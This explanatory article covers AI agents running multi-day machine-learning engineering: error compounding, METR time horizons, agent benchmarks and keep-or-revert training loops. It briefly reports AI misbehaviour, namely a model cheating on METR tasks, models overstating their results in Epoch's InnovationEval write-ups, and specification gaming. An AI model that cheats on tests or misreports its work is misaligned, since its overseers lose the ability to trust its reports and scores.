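# Automating Multi-Day Machine-Learning Engineering with AI Agents: What Breaks and What People Still Decide

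## How a multi-day machine-learning job differs from a chatbot task

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building and improving computer models that learn from examples, such as models that rank posts in a feed, transcribe speech or write text. Companies and research groups now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. These agents edit training code, start jobs on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), read the scores and choose the next experiment. Some work for days or weeks, and many of the problems that arise in that time do not occur in a chat.

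### A week of machine-learning engineering

Suppose a company wants a language model that answers customers' questions from its product manuals. An engineer starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and plans its post-training, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions or do a task well. The engineer also needs an objective, a measured quantity to improve, such as the share of 500 test questions that the model answers correctly.

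The engineer then collects questions with good answers as training data, removes duplicates, and takes out anything that also appears in the test, since a model trained on the test will score well without having learned much. Next, the engineer edits the training code, which runs the model on batches of examples and adjusts its weights, the model's internal numbers, after each batch to reduce its errors. The engineer submits this code to the cluster as a training job and waits for the run to finish, which takes anywhere from minutes to days.

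As the job runs, it logs its loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples. A loss curve that falls and then flattens is a good sign, while a sharp rise often means that the weights are changing too fast. If a machine dies overnight, the engineer restarts the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. When the job ends, the engineer scores the new model. Suppose it gets 71% and the old recipe got 70%. Scores vary partly by chance, for example because of the order of the training examples, so the engineer may run a variance probe, which repeats the old recipe unchanged to see how much its score moves. If the old recipe scores anywhere from 69% to 72%, the 71% is not yet evidence that the new recipe is better.

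After that, the engineer picks another experiment and the cycle begins again. A campaign is the whole project, made up of many training jobs aimed at one goal. A careful campaign has gates, which are checks that a plan or result must pass before anyone uses compute, records a claim or releases a model. Gates are needed partly because the test score is an offline metric, meaning it is computed on stored data, and real customers may react differently. They are also needed because scores can rise without the model getting better. If the grading program favours long answers, training will produce long answers. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

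How much of the work an agent can take over depends partly on how easily a program can check the result. A task is verifiable if a program can score its result quickly and reliably, such as making a training step run faster. In an open-ended task, part of the work is deciding what counts as a good result. Making a model's answers more helpful is open-ended until someone chooses a test for helpfulness.

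An agent doing an engineer's job also needs a harness, the software around the model that decides when it runs, what it reads, which tools it has and what it may do. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, called its context window, and a week of logs is many times longer than that. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that work can continue. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. These vary independently. For example, a harness that summarises heavily can let a model with a small context window work through a long task, though the summaries may omit an important detail.

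### Beside a chatbot request

Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a spreadsheet formula sees the answer within seconds and, if it is wrong, can send another message. In a training campaign, feedback takes hours. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a 31-day campaign on a large recommendation system in which the median completed run took 3.54 hours from submission to score. An agent that waited for each result before trying its next idea would get about seven tries a day. Agents therefore spend most of a campaign waiting. In the 104-hour post-training campaign that *Athanor* (2026) documents, they were reasoning or running tools about 9% of the time.

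GPU time makes mistakes expensive. The campaign in *Athanor* cost about $11,800, with 9% spent on the agents' use of a language model and the rest on GPU time at $3.49 an hour. The totals in *MLE Agents* imply roughly 64 GPUs per job, so a four-hour run with one wrong setting uses about 250 GPU-hours before the score can reveal the mistake.

A chatbot task takes one or a few steps, while a multi-day machine-learning job can take thousands. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a model over six days. Together they made 43,966 tool calls and ran 5,391 GPU jobs, an average of about 4,400 calls and 540 jobs per agent. Many of these steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a data filter that wrongly discards a fifth of the examples on the first day affects every later score until someone notices. Step counts differ from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in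 human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

A multi-day job also has more state to preserve than a chat, and that state is more scattered. A user can carry a chat's state into a new window by pasting in the conversation. A multi-day job depends on dataset versions, code changes, checkpoints, queued runs, past scores, and the reasons for dropping an idea. Those reasons are probably the easiest to lose, because losing them doesn't cause a crash, and the agent may then repeat the failed experiment.

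Chatbot answers also vary between attempts, but the user can read each one and judge it. A campaign's result is a number that depends partly on chance, and measuring how much requires more runs. In *MLE Agents*, 155 of the 1,252 completed runs, or about one in eight, were variance probes, which measured this variation and tested no new idea.

Finally, a multi-day job is supervised less closely than a chatbot task. A chatbot's user supervises it just by reading every reply, but nobody reads 4,400 tool calls as they happen. Instead, there is usually a "human on the loop", who reviews and redirects the agent from time to time while it keeps working. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, report a ten-day campaign in which that person checked in once a day.

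### Four limits that a long job crosses

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that a job's length matters less than which of four limits it outlasts: the context window of one model call, the lifetime of the process that runs the agent, the time between a person's check-ins, and the time between component failures. In a chat, the user handles all four by restating what the model has lost, reopening a closed session, typing the next prompt and pressing retry, but in a week-long job something else has to do this.

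Once the work exceeds the context window, the agent has to act on a compressed record of it. Someone must decide in advance what that record keeps, and the harness has to maintain it. Processes also end when servers restart or sessions time out, and anything that existed only in the process, including the context, is lost. So the harness must keep the goal, the plan and the status of every running job in files from which a new process can reconstruct the state of the work.

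When the person is away, nobody types the next prompt, so the harness needs a timer to wake the agent, a written goal, and rules for which decisions the agent may make alone and which must wait for the person.

Component failures can happen far too often for a person to handle each one. In *MLE Agents*, 2,798 attempts failed or were retried over 31 days, an average of one every sixteen minutes, overwhelmingly because of temporary infrastructure errors. Ordinary software has to handle most of these failures by detecting that a job has died and restarting it.

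A model with a much larger context window would still face the other three limits. Restarting helps with only some failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents on question-answering tasks. In 35 of the runs, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

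### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The standard argument for why long jobs fail concerns errors that, unlike a crash, leave the job running and can go unnoticed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then *N* steps all succeed with probability *p*^*N*. At 99.9% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.7% for 5,000 steps, which is slightly more than the number one agent took in *RSI Arena*.

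If each step has an error rate *e* and a share *c* of errors is caught and repaired, the rate of unrepaired errors is *e*(1 − *c*) per step. The chance of finishing *N* steps without an unrepaired error is then (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*N*. With *e* at 0.1% and *c* at 95%, the chance for 5,000 steps rises to 78%.

| Errors caught and repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
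| 50% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

The expected number of unrepaired errors is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of steps, *e* is the error rate per step, and *c* is the fraction of errors repaired. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 5,000-step job would end with an average of 5 errors with no repair and 0.25 with 95% repair. Repairing 95% of errors therefore helps as much as cutting the error rate per step to a twentieth, which is why so much of the engineering around agents goes into checks.

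The formula is inaccurate in at least two ways. It assumes that steps are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood its data will probably make several related mistakes in a row. It also assumes that every unrepaired error is fatal, which is untrue for much of a machine-learning campaign. The 1,097 candidate runs in *MLE Agents* were attempts to beat the current best model, and a candidate that falls short wastes its compute but leaves that model unchanged. Errors are more serious in the parts that all candidates share, such as the training data, the scoring code and the objective.

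Chen and colleagues therefore call independent compounding a useful null model rather than a law. They cite a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the context window filling up. If errors compounded independently, performance would instead decline smoothly as runs got longer.

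### What studies of long tasks found

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied task length. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks covering websites, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. They started with tasks they had checked were solvable, then lengthened them by inserting steps that no solution could skip or by joining several tasks into one. Each longer version included the shorter one. The study gathered over 3,100 runs, and its main models were GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, both well behind the current frontier.

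As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell slowly, then dropped sharply at a length that differed by domain. The drop was steepest for robot arms, where the GPT-5 agent's success rate went from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4%. Independent errors compounding over more steps cannot produce that curve. A task with a 92.6% success rate would have to be repeated about 34 times before the chance of succeeding every time fell to 7.4%, but the robot agents were failing at around three manipulations in sequence.

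This is probably partly because the robot agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so the agent could not see a dropped cube and pick it up again. The robot result therefore shows how an agent performs on long tasks when it cannot correct mistakes, and is weak evidence about agents that read the outcome of each step.

HORIZON also uses a language model to sort failures into seven types. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's. Four types, which arise while the task is running, made up 72.5% of failures. These were trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, and earlier mistakes carried forward. Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%, so on these figures even a perfect memory would not prevent most failures.

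In a study of dependent calls to web services, models completed long chains more often than the formula predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of the same subtasks. Multiplying the single-subtask success rates predicts 41.4% success on the 20-subtask chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which counts only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs also often needed fewer than 20 calls. The rest of the gap plausibly reflects correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too, so failures cluster. The failures did cluster, as in 77% of them the agent brought the system to the correct final state but then gave a faulty answer, and nearly all of those cases came from two of the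 nine simulated services.

So the same formula is far too optimistic for one set of agents and too pessimistic for another. Step-by-step data from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, help to explain why. They collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, terminal-based computer use and bioinformatics. The average run length was between 10 and 33 steps in each domain, and the longest run had 200. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type.

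Mistakes in these data are far from independent. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. For the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of mistakes, but the runs that do go wrong contain more mistakes on average. At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of all steps end up wrong. If those mistakes were independent, a 28-step run would be free of them about 25% of the time; with the measured clustering, it is free of them about 43% of the time.

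These error rates are also thirty to fifty times the 0.1% in the worked example. Models newer than those in this corpus, which includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, presumably err less. Still, at a 3% error rate, an agent that runs for six days and makes 4,400 tool calls would introduce about 130 new mistakes. Agents do finish such jobs, so either most of the mistakes do little harm or something repairs them.

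Agents often don't recover from their first mistake. In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never solved the task, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. In 343 runs, the agent reached a solution despite one. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results as directional because they rest on smaller samples. Their analysis of first mistakes also leaves out about 43% of the failed runs, which got worse gradually and had no single step that caused the failure.

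Software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but recovered 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages caught what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time. If the formula uses these rates as the share of errors repaired, with 0.1% errors per step, a 5,000-step job would succeed 25% of the time at the software agents' recovery rate and under 2% at the computer-use agents' rate. This is only a rough guide, because the recovery rates are shares of runs rather than errors. Both rates are far below the assumed 95%.

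Machine-learning work seems to fall into both categories. A misspelt variable stops the job with an error message, much as in ordinary programming, but a job that trains on the wrong data finishes normally and returns a believable score. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs likewise ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

When a run failed, its log often contained the evidence needed for a repair. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated, the fault was typically introduced less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the fault appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't measure how often agents act on such evidence and succeed.

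Having a second model check the log for mistakes partly works. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in failed runs. None pinpointed it in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs, although they were much better at telling that a run had gone wrong. A small model trained for the purpose did better. When it chose among several attempts at each terminal task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method requires several attempts at the same task, and few teams could afford to repeat a 31-day, 360,000-GPU-hour campaign to keep the best result.

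## Choosing the job: what agents finish and what they do not

Before starting a long campaign, a team needs some idea of which jobs an agent is likely to finish. The best-known measure for this is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research group, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Before that, researchers mostly relied on fixed sets of machine-learning problems, such as OpenAI's MLE-bench, which contains 75 Kaggle competitions, and METR's RE-Bench, whose research-engineering problems later became part of the time-horizon tests.

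### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to finish it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

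Each agent then gets six tries at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

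Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and for a given β a more capable agent has a higher α. When *p* is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* equals α/β.

This formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve fitted to the results, and in their fuller version they also let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. The new curves also predicted success better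 on data not used to fit them.

This matters more for early models on the chart, such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, than for the models people now trust with training jobs. Nguyen and Fithian show that "twice the horizon" has no fixed meaning, which is a problem for a measure that appeals to people because its units are easy to understand. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

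### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

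The length of checkable tasks that agents can finish has continued to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

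The results were weaker where the work needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result applies directly to machine-learning engineering, because in every campaign someone has to design the test used to judge whether a model has improved.

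### What a one-week horizon leaves open

A 50% success rate is far from dependable. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is 8 hours. The curve through those two points gives a 90% horizon of about 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty in that range. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

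The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and an agent's chance on a particular job can be much higher or lower. METR looked at the results of a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a job again would help only with the mixed group. A team can learn more by trying an agent on a small job of the kind the team plans to give it than from METR's average.

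The hours are human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agents in *RSI Arena* kept working for six days, but that does not show that they could do what takes a person six days. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers or recent hires, so an engineer who already knows the code might do a "40-hour" task in much less time.

METR's time-horizon estimates are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of those who succeeded understate the difficulty of a task that others failed. A systematic error as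 large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend too, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

### What agents have done on training work

Agents have done best at improving a training program that already works. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, before the model's release. METR (2026) judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a strong speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought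 Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unattended runs with 18 models on a version of the contest about the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9% in 6.1 days. The listed scores suggest that each made about half of that progress in the first 24 hours, so the agents kept finding improvements after the first day, but much more slowly.

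Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* gave each of 27 models a similar job: improve a small language-model training program in 24 hours with one GPU. Vals AI then retrained the result and scored it on hidden text in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. All 27 improved on the starting score of 1.37. Three, led by Claude Fable 5.2 at 0.823, also beat the published human result of 0.85 that Vals AI used as a reference. That result dates from 2019 and came from a different setup, so beating it doesn't show that an agent matches today's best engineers.

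The best-known case from inside a company comes from OpenAI, which released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. The largest, Sol, post-trained the smallest, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely specified prompt to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the script and check that everything was running correctly. At the launch, OpenAI's Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

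Jason Liu, also at OpenAI, later gave a narrower account. Most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol itself. Sol's job was to adapt that setup to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, and still called it "a huge deal". Saving up to four person-weeks is valuable, but the case is evidence about adapting and running a setup that people had mostly written. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is also cautious, reporting that none of the three models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

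Another of Vals AI's tasks shows how much harder post-training is when the agent has to find the recipe. Each agent had 30 hours on sixteen GPUs to make an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, better at financial analysis. Before this training, the model scored 35.4% on 126 hidden questions. Only 7 of the 27 agents raised that score, 2 matched it, and 18 submitted a model that scored lower. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the 18, at 33.8%. That is a difference of about two questions and could easily be chance, but ten agents ended below 25%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 44.5%, compared with a reference score of 59.4% set by a stronger model from another company.

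One likely reason is that the agents had little data for measuring their progress on the finance task. They had 27 sample questions, whereas in the language-model task they could test each idea on 100 million bytes of held-out text. With a success rate of about 35%, chance alone typically moves a score on 27 questions by about nine percentage points, which is as large as the best agent's entire gain. An agent relying on those questions could hardly tell whether a new checkpoint was better or worse than the old one.

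### Where they fall short

Agents could post-train Qwen with known methods. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a new one. Its InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents a problem for which researchers had recently found a better training method that the agents had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the gain from the researchers' method and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

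Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results aren't clear evidence of fast progress at invention. Recognising that a published idea fits a problem is useful, but it is a different skill from coming up with the idea.

Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded the results by hand and found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

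On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of whether its job is finished. METR (2026) had noticed similar problems in June, when Mythos 5 did well on hard software tasks but chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information on a more open-ended research task. Similarly, in a Princeton-led study from the same summer, agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected the answers.

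### Is the gap closing?

Some researchers expect agents to catch up on open-ended work along the same curve. METR has found exponential growth in several other domains, at different levels, so work that agents do badly today might be only a year or two behind. Results on Vals AI's finance task partly support this. Successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.7 to 5.5, scored 17%, 35%, 42% and 45%, and Claude Fable rose from 34% for version 5 to 40% for version 5.2. But the scores of OpenAI's models rose and fell. GPT-5.4 scored 35%, GPT-5.5 scored 1.5%, GPT-6 Sol scored 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 29%.

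Others think that progress on verifiable tasks is weak evidence about other tasks. They point out that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a program rewards its successes. This is hard to do when nobody can write such a program. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, commenting on METR's update, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

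Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sceptical case using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Extending METR's chart to September 2026 using benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides.

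Part of that gap probably comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, whereas a company's own engineers know their code and would finish sooner, so the same work counts as a shorter task by the company's measure. Some staff requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfill, an objection Naam's post discusses. It is unclear how much of a thirtyfold gap these differences explain, but a manager should not expect an agent with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks to be dependable for a week of the company's own work.

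The strongest recent evidence for continued catching up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This was more than many had expected, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

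In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes this to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the rate of progress to have doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

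The evidence for the doubling is harder to judge from outside. Much of the public case rests on an index of benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on that index and no decisive evidence of its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

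Even if research has doubled in speed, both sides can explain it. If agents do a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, so a doubling needs only *s* = 50%. Agents could produce it by doing all the coding and job-running and none of the judgment. The two sides disagree about what comes next. If agents stay poor at open-ended work, that work will soon limit further gains, since a tenfold speed-up would need agents to do 90% of the work. METR saw no such bottleneck, which favours the optimists, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

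The sceptical view is the better guide to choosing a job today because it matches what happened when people gave agents open-ended work and graded the results. The argument that agents are catching up is a good reason to repeat the trial every few months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an agent that failed a job in spring may have a successor that can finish it by autumn, especially if a program can score the work.

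### A test for handing a job over

These cases suggest a rule of thumb. A job is a good candidate for an agent if it has a score that can be computed quickly, a known recipe, a bounded cost and an easy way to undo the result. If one of these is missing, the team can often split the job or fix the problem before starting.

A score is good enough if it comes back within hours and can detect the improvement the team wants. Detecting a smaller improvement takes a larger test. The company with the product manuals has 500 test questions and a success rate of 70%, so chance typically moves its score by about two points. An agent can find a five-point gain with that test, but it may pursue a one-point gain that is only chance.

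A recipe is known if someone has already run it with a good result and the agent has access to the settings. Luna's post-training clearly had a known recipe, while the problem in InnovationEval was designed not to have one. When there is no known recipe, a person can choose the method and let the agent write, run and tune the code.

The cost is bounded if the team can work out the worst case in advance. Twenty four-hour runs on eight GPUs use 640 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,200 at the $3.49 per GPU-hour given in *Athanor*, plus the cost of the agent's language-model use. Whether that is good value depends on what people would charge for the same gain. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun costs $2,500 in human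 labour. If an agent's experiments and language-model use cost more than that for the same improvement, the job may be better left to a person even though the agent could finish it.

An agent's work is easy to undo when the old model stays in place until someone accepts the new one. In Vals AI's finance task, Fable 5.1 trained two candidates, rejected both because their answers were no better, and went back to the original weights with improved instructions. It still scored 40.0%, the fourth-best result. Deleting checkpoints, overwriting data shared with other projects, and releasing a model to customers are much harder to reverse, and a person should approve those steps even if an agent does everything else.

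By this test, the company could let an agent retrain its model on the latest manuals, using last quarter's recipe, a fixed budget and the 500 questions. It should not yet ask the agent to make the answers more helpful, because helpfulness still has no score.

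## Setting the objective and the rule for accepting a change

Before the agent starts, the team has to write down which metric the agent should improve and when a change counts as an improvement. The harness applies this acceptance rule hundreds of times without human review, so a small flaw in the rule affects everything the agent builds afterwards.

### The keep-or-revert loop

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is about the simplest loop that works. The agent may edit only one file, which holds the training code for a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and reads one score, the bits per byte on held-out text. If the score improves on the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it reverts the file and tries something else.

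Karpathy left the loop running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (about 3%). Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, reports that with this speedup the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. It also notes that skilled people had already been tuning the code for months.

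Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. He also wrote that agents could work this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Such a metric may be enough for the loop to run, but it can still lead the agent to the wrong changes.

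### What short runs hide

An autoresearch score measures how much a model learns in five minutes on one particular GPU, so it favours changes that help early in training. An engineer who described an overnight run for the technology publisher O'Reilly got the largest gain from halving the batch size, the number of examples per weight update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, but they may be a poor choice for a run of five days. Halving the batch size also gave the biggest gain in a session described by adlrocha, who warns that such results don't transfer from one machine to another.

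A change that wins in short training runs can lose in longer ones. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) compares two ways of training language models that pass their input through the same layers several times. One traces errors back through more of those passes, while the other traces them through fewer and uses the time saved for extra updates. Extra updates won all five trials on a small budget. When the researchers extended four of the trials to four times the budget, the advantage of extra updates shrank in all four, and the other method won in three. A keep-or-revert loop would have run only the small trials and missed this reversal.

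*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports the same problem in a ten-week project where an agent designed an image-recognition model. Some settings that the agent had tuned on small datasets were wrong for a larger one. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest rechecking earlier decisions whenever the scale changes. They also point out that keep-or-revert is a form of greedy hill-climbing, so the agent never keeps a change that lowers the score now but would allow a bigger gain later.

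Short runs are still useful, since Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model. He expects large labs to have agents tune small models first and then try the most promising ideas on bigger ones. An improvement in a five-minute run is then a reason to test the change for longer, and the result of the longer test determines whether to adopt it.

Autoresearch also judges each change on a single run. In one early session, the agent kept a new random seed, 137 in place of 42, as an improvement. The seed only determines the random choices in training, so the gain came from chance and not from a better training method. A developer who writes as czhou578 logged a subtler case in a small replication, where the agent kept a change that lowered the loss from 1.2515 to 1.2507. Each version was run only once, which isn't enough to tell whether the gain is real.

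The amount of noise depends on what varies between runs. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra models and found that the random initial weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness during training had little effect. A team that repeats its baseline from the same initial weights could therefore badly underestimate the noise.

Prime Intellect explains that the organisers of the NanoGPT speedrun require results to clear a statistical noise floor, so that nobody wins by hunting for a lucky seed. In the version that *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, a record is the average of eight runs with different seeds, which cuts the noise to about 35% of a single run's. Eight runs per change are practical for a small model, but much less so when each run occupies 64 GPUs for four hours.

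An acceptance rule also works only if the code that ran is the code the agent wrote. In the overnight run for O'Reilly, a code-checking tool changed a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The scores stayed plausible, and the engineer lost about four hours of computing before finding the cause in the logs. Comparing the file just before each run with the version the agent had saved would have caught the change.

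### Meta's search-ranking campaign

*MLE Agents*, the source of several earlier figures, describes a much larger loop that Matthew Li, Albert Jiongqian Liang and Dilip Raj ran at Meta. Their agent worked on the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type anything. The search system handles over a billion requests a day.

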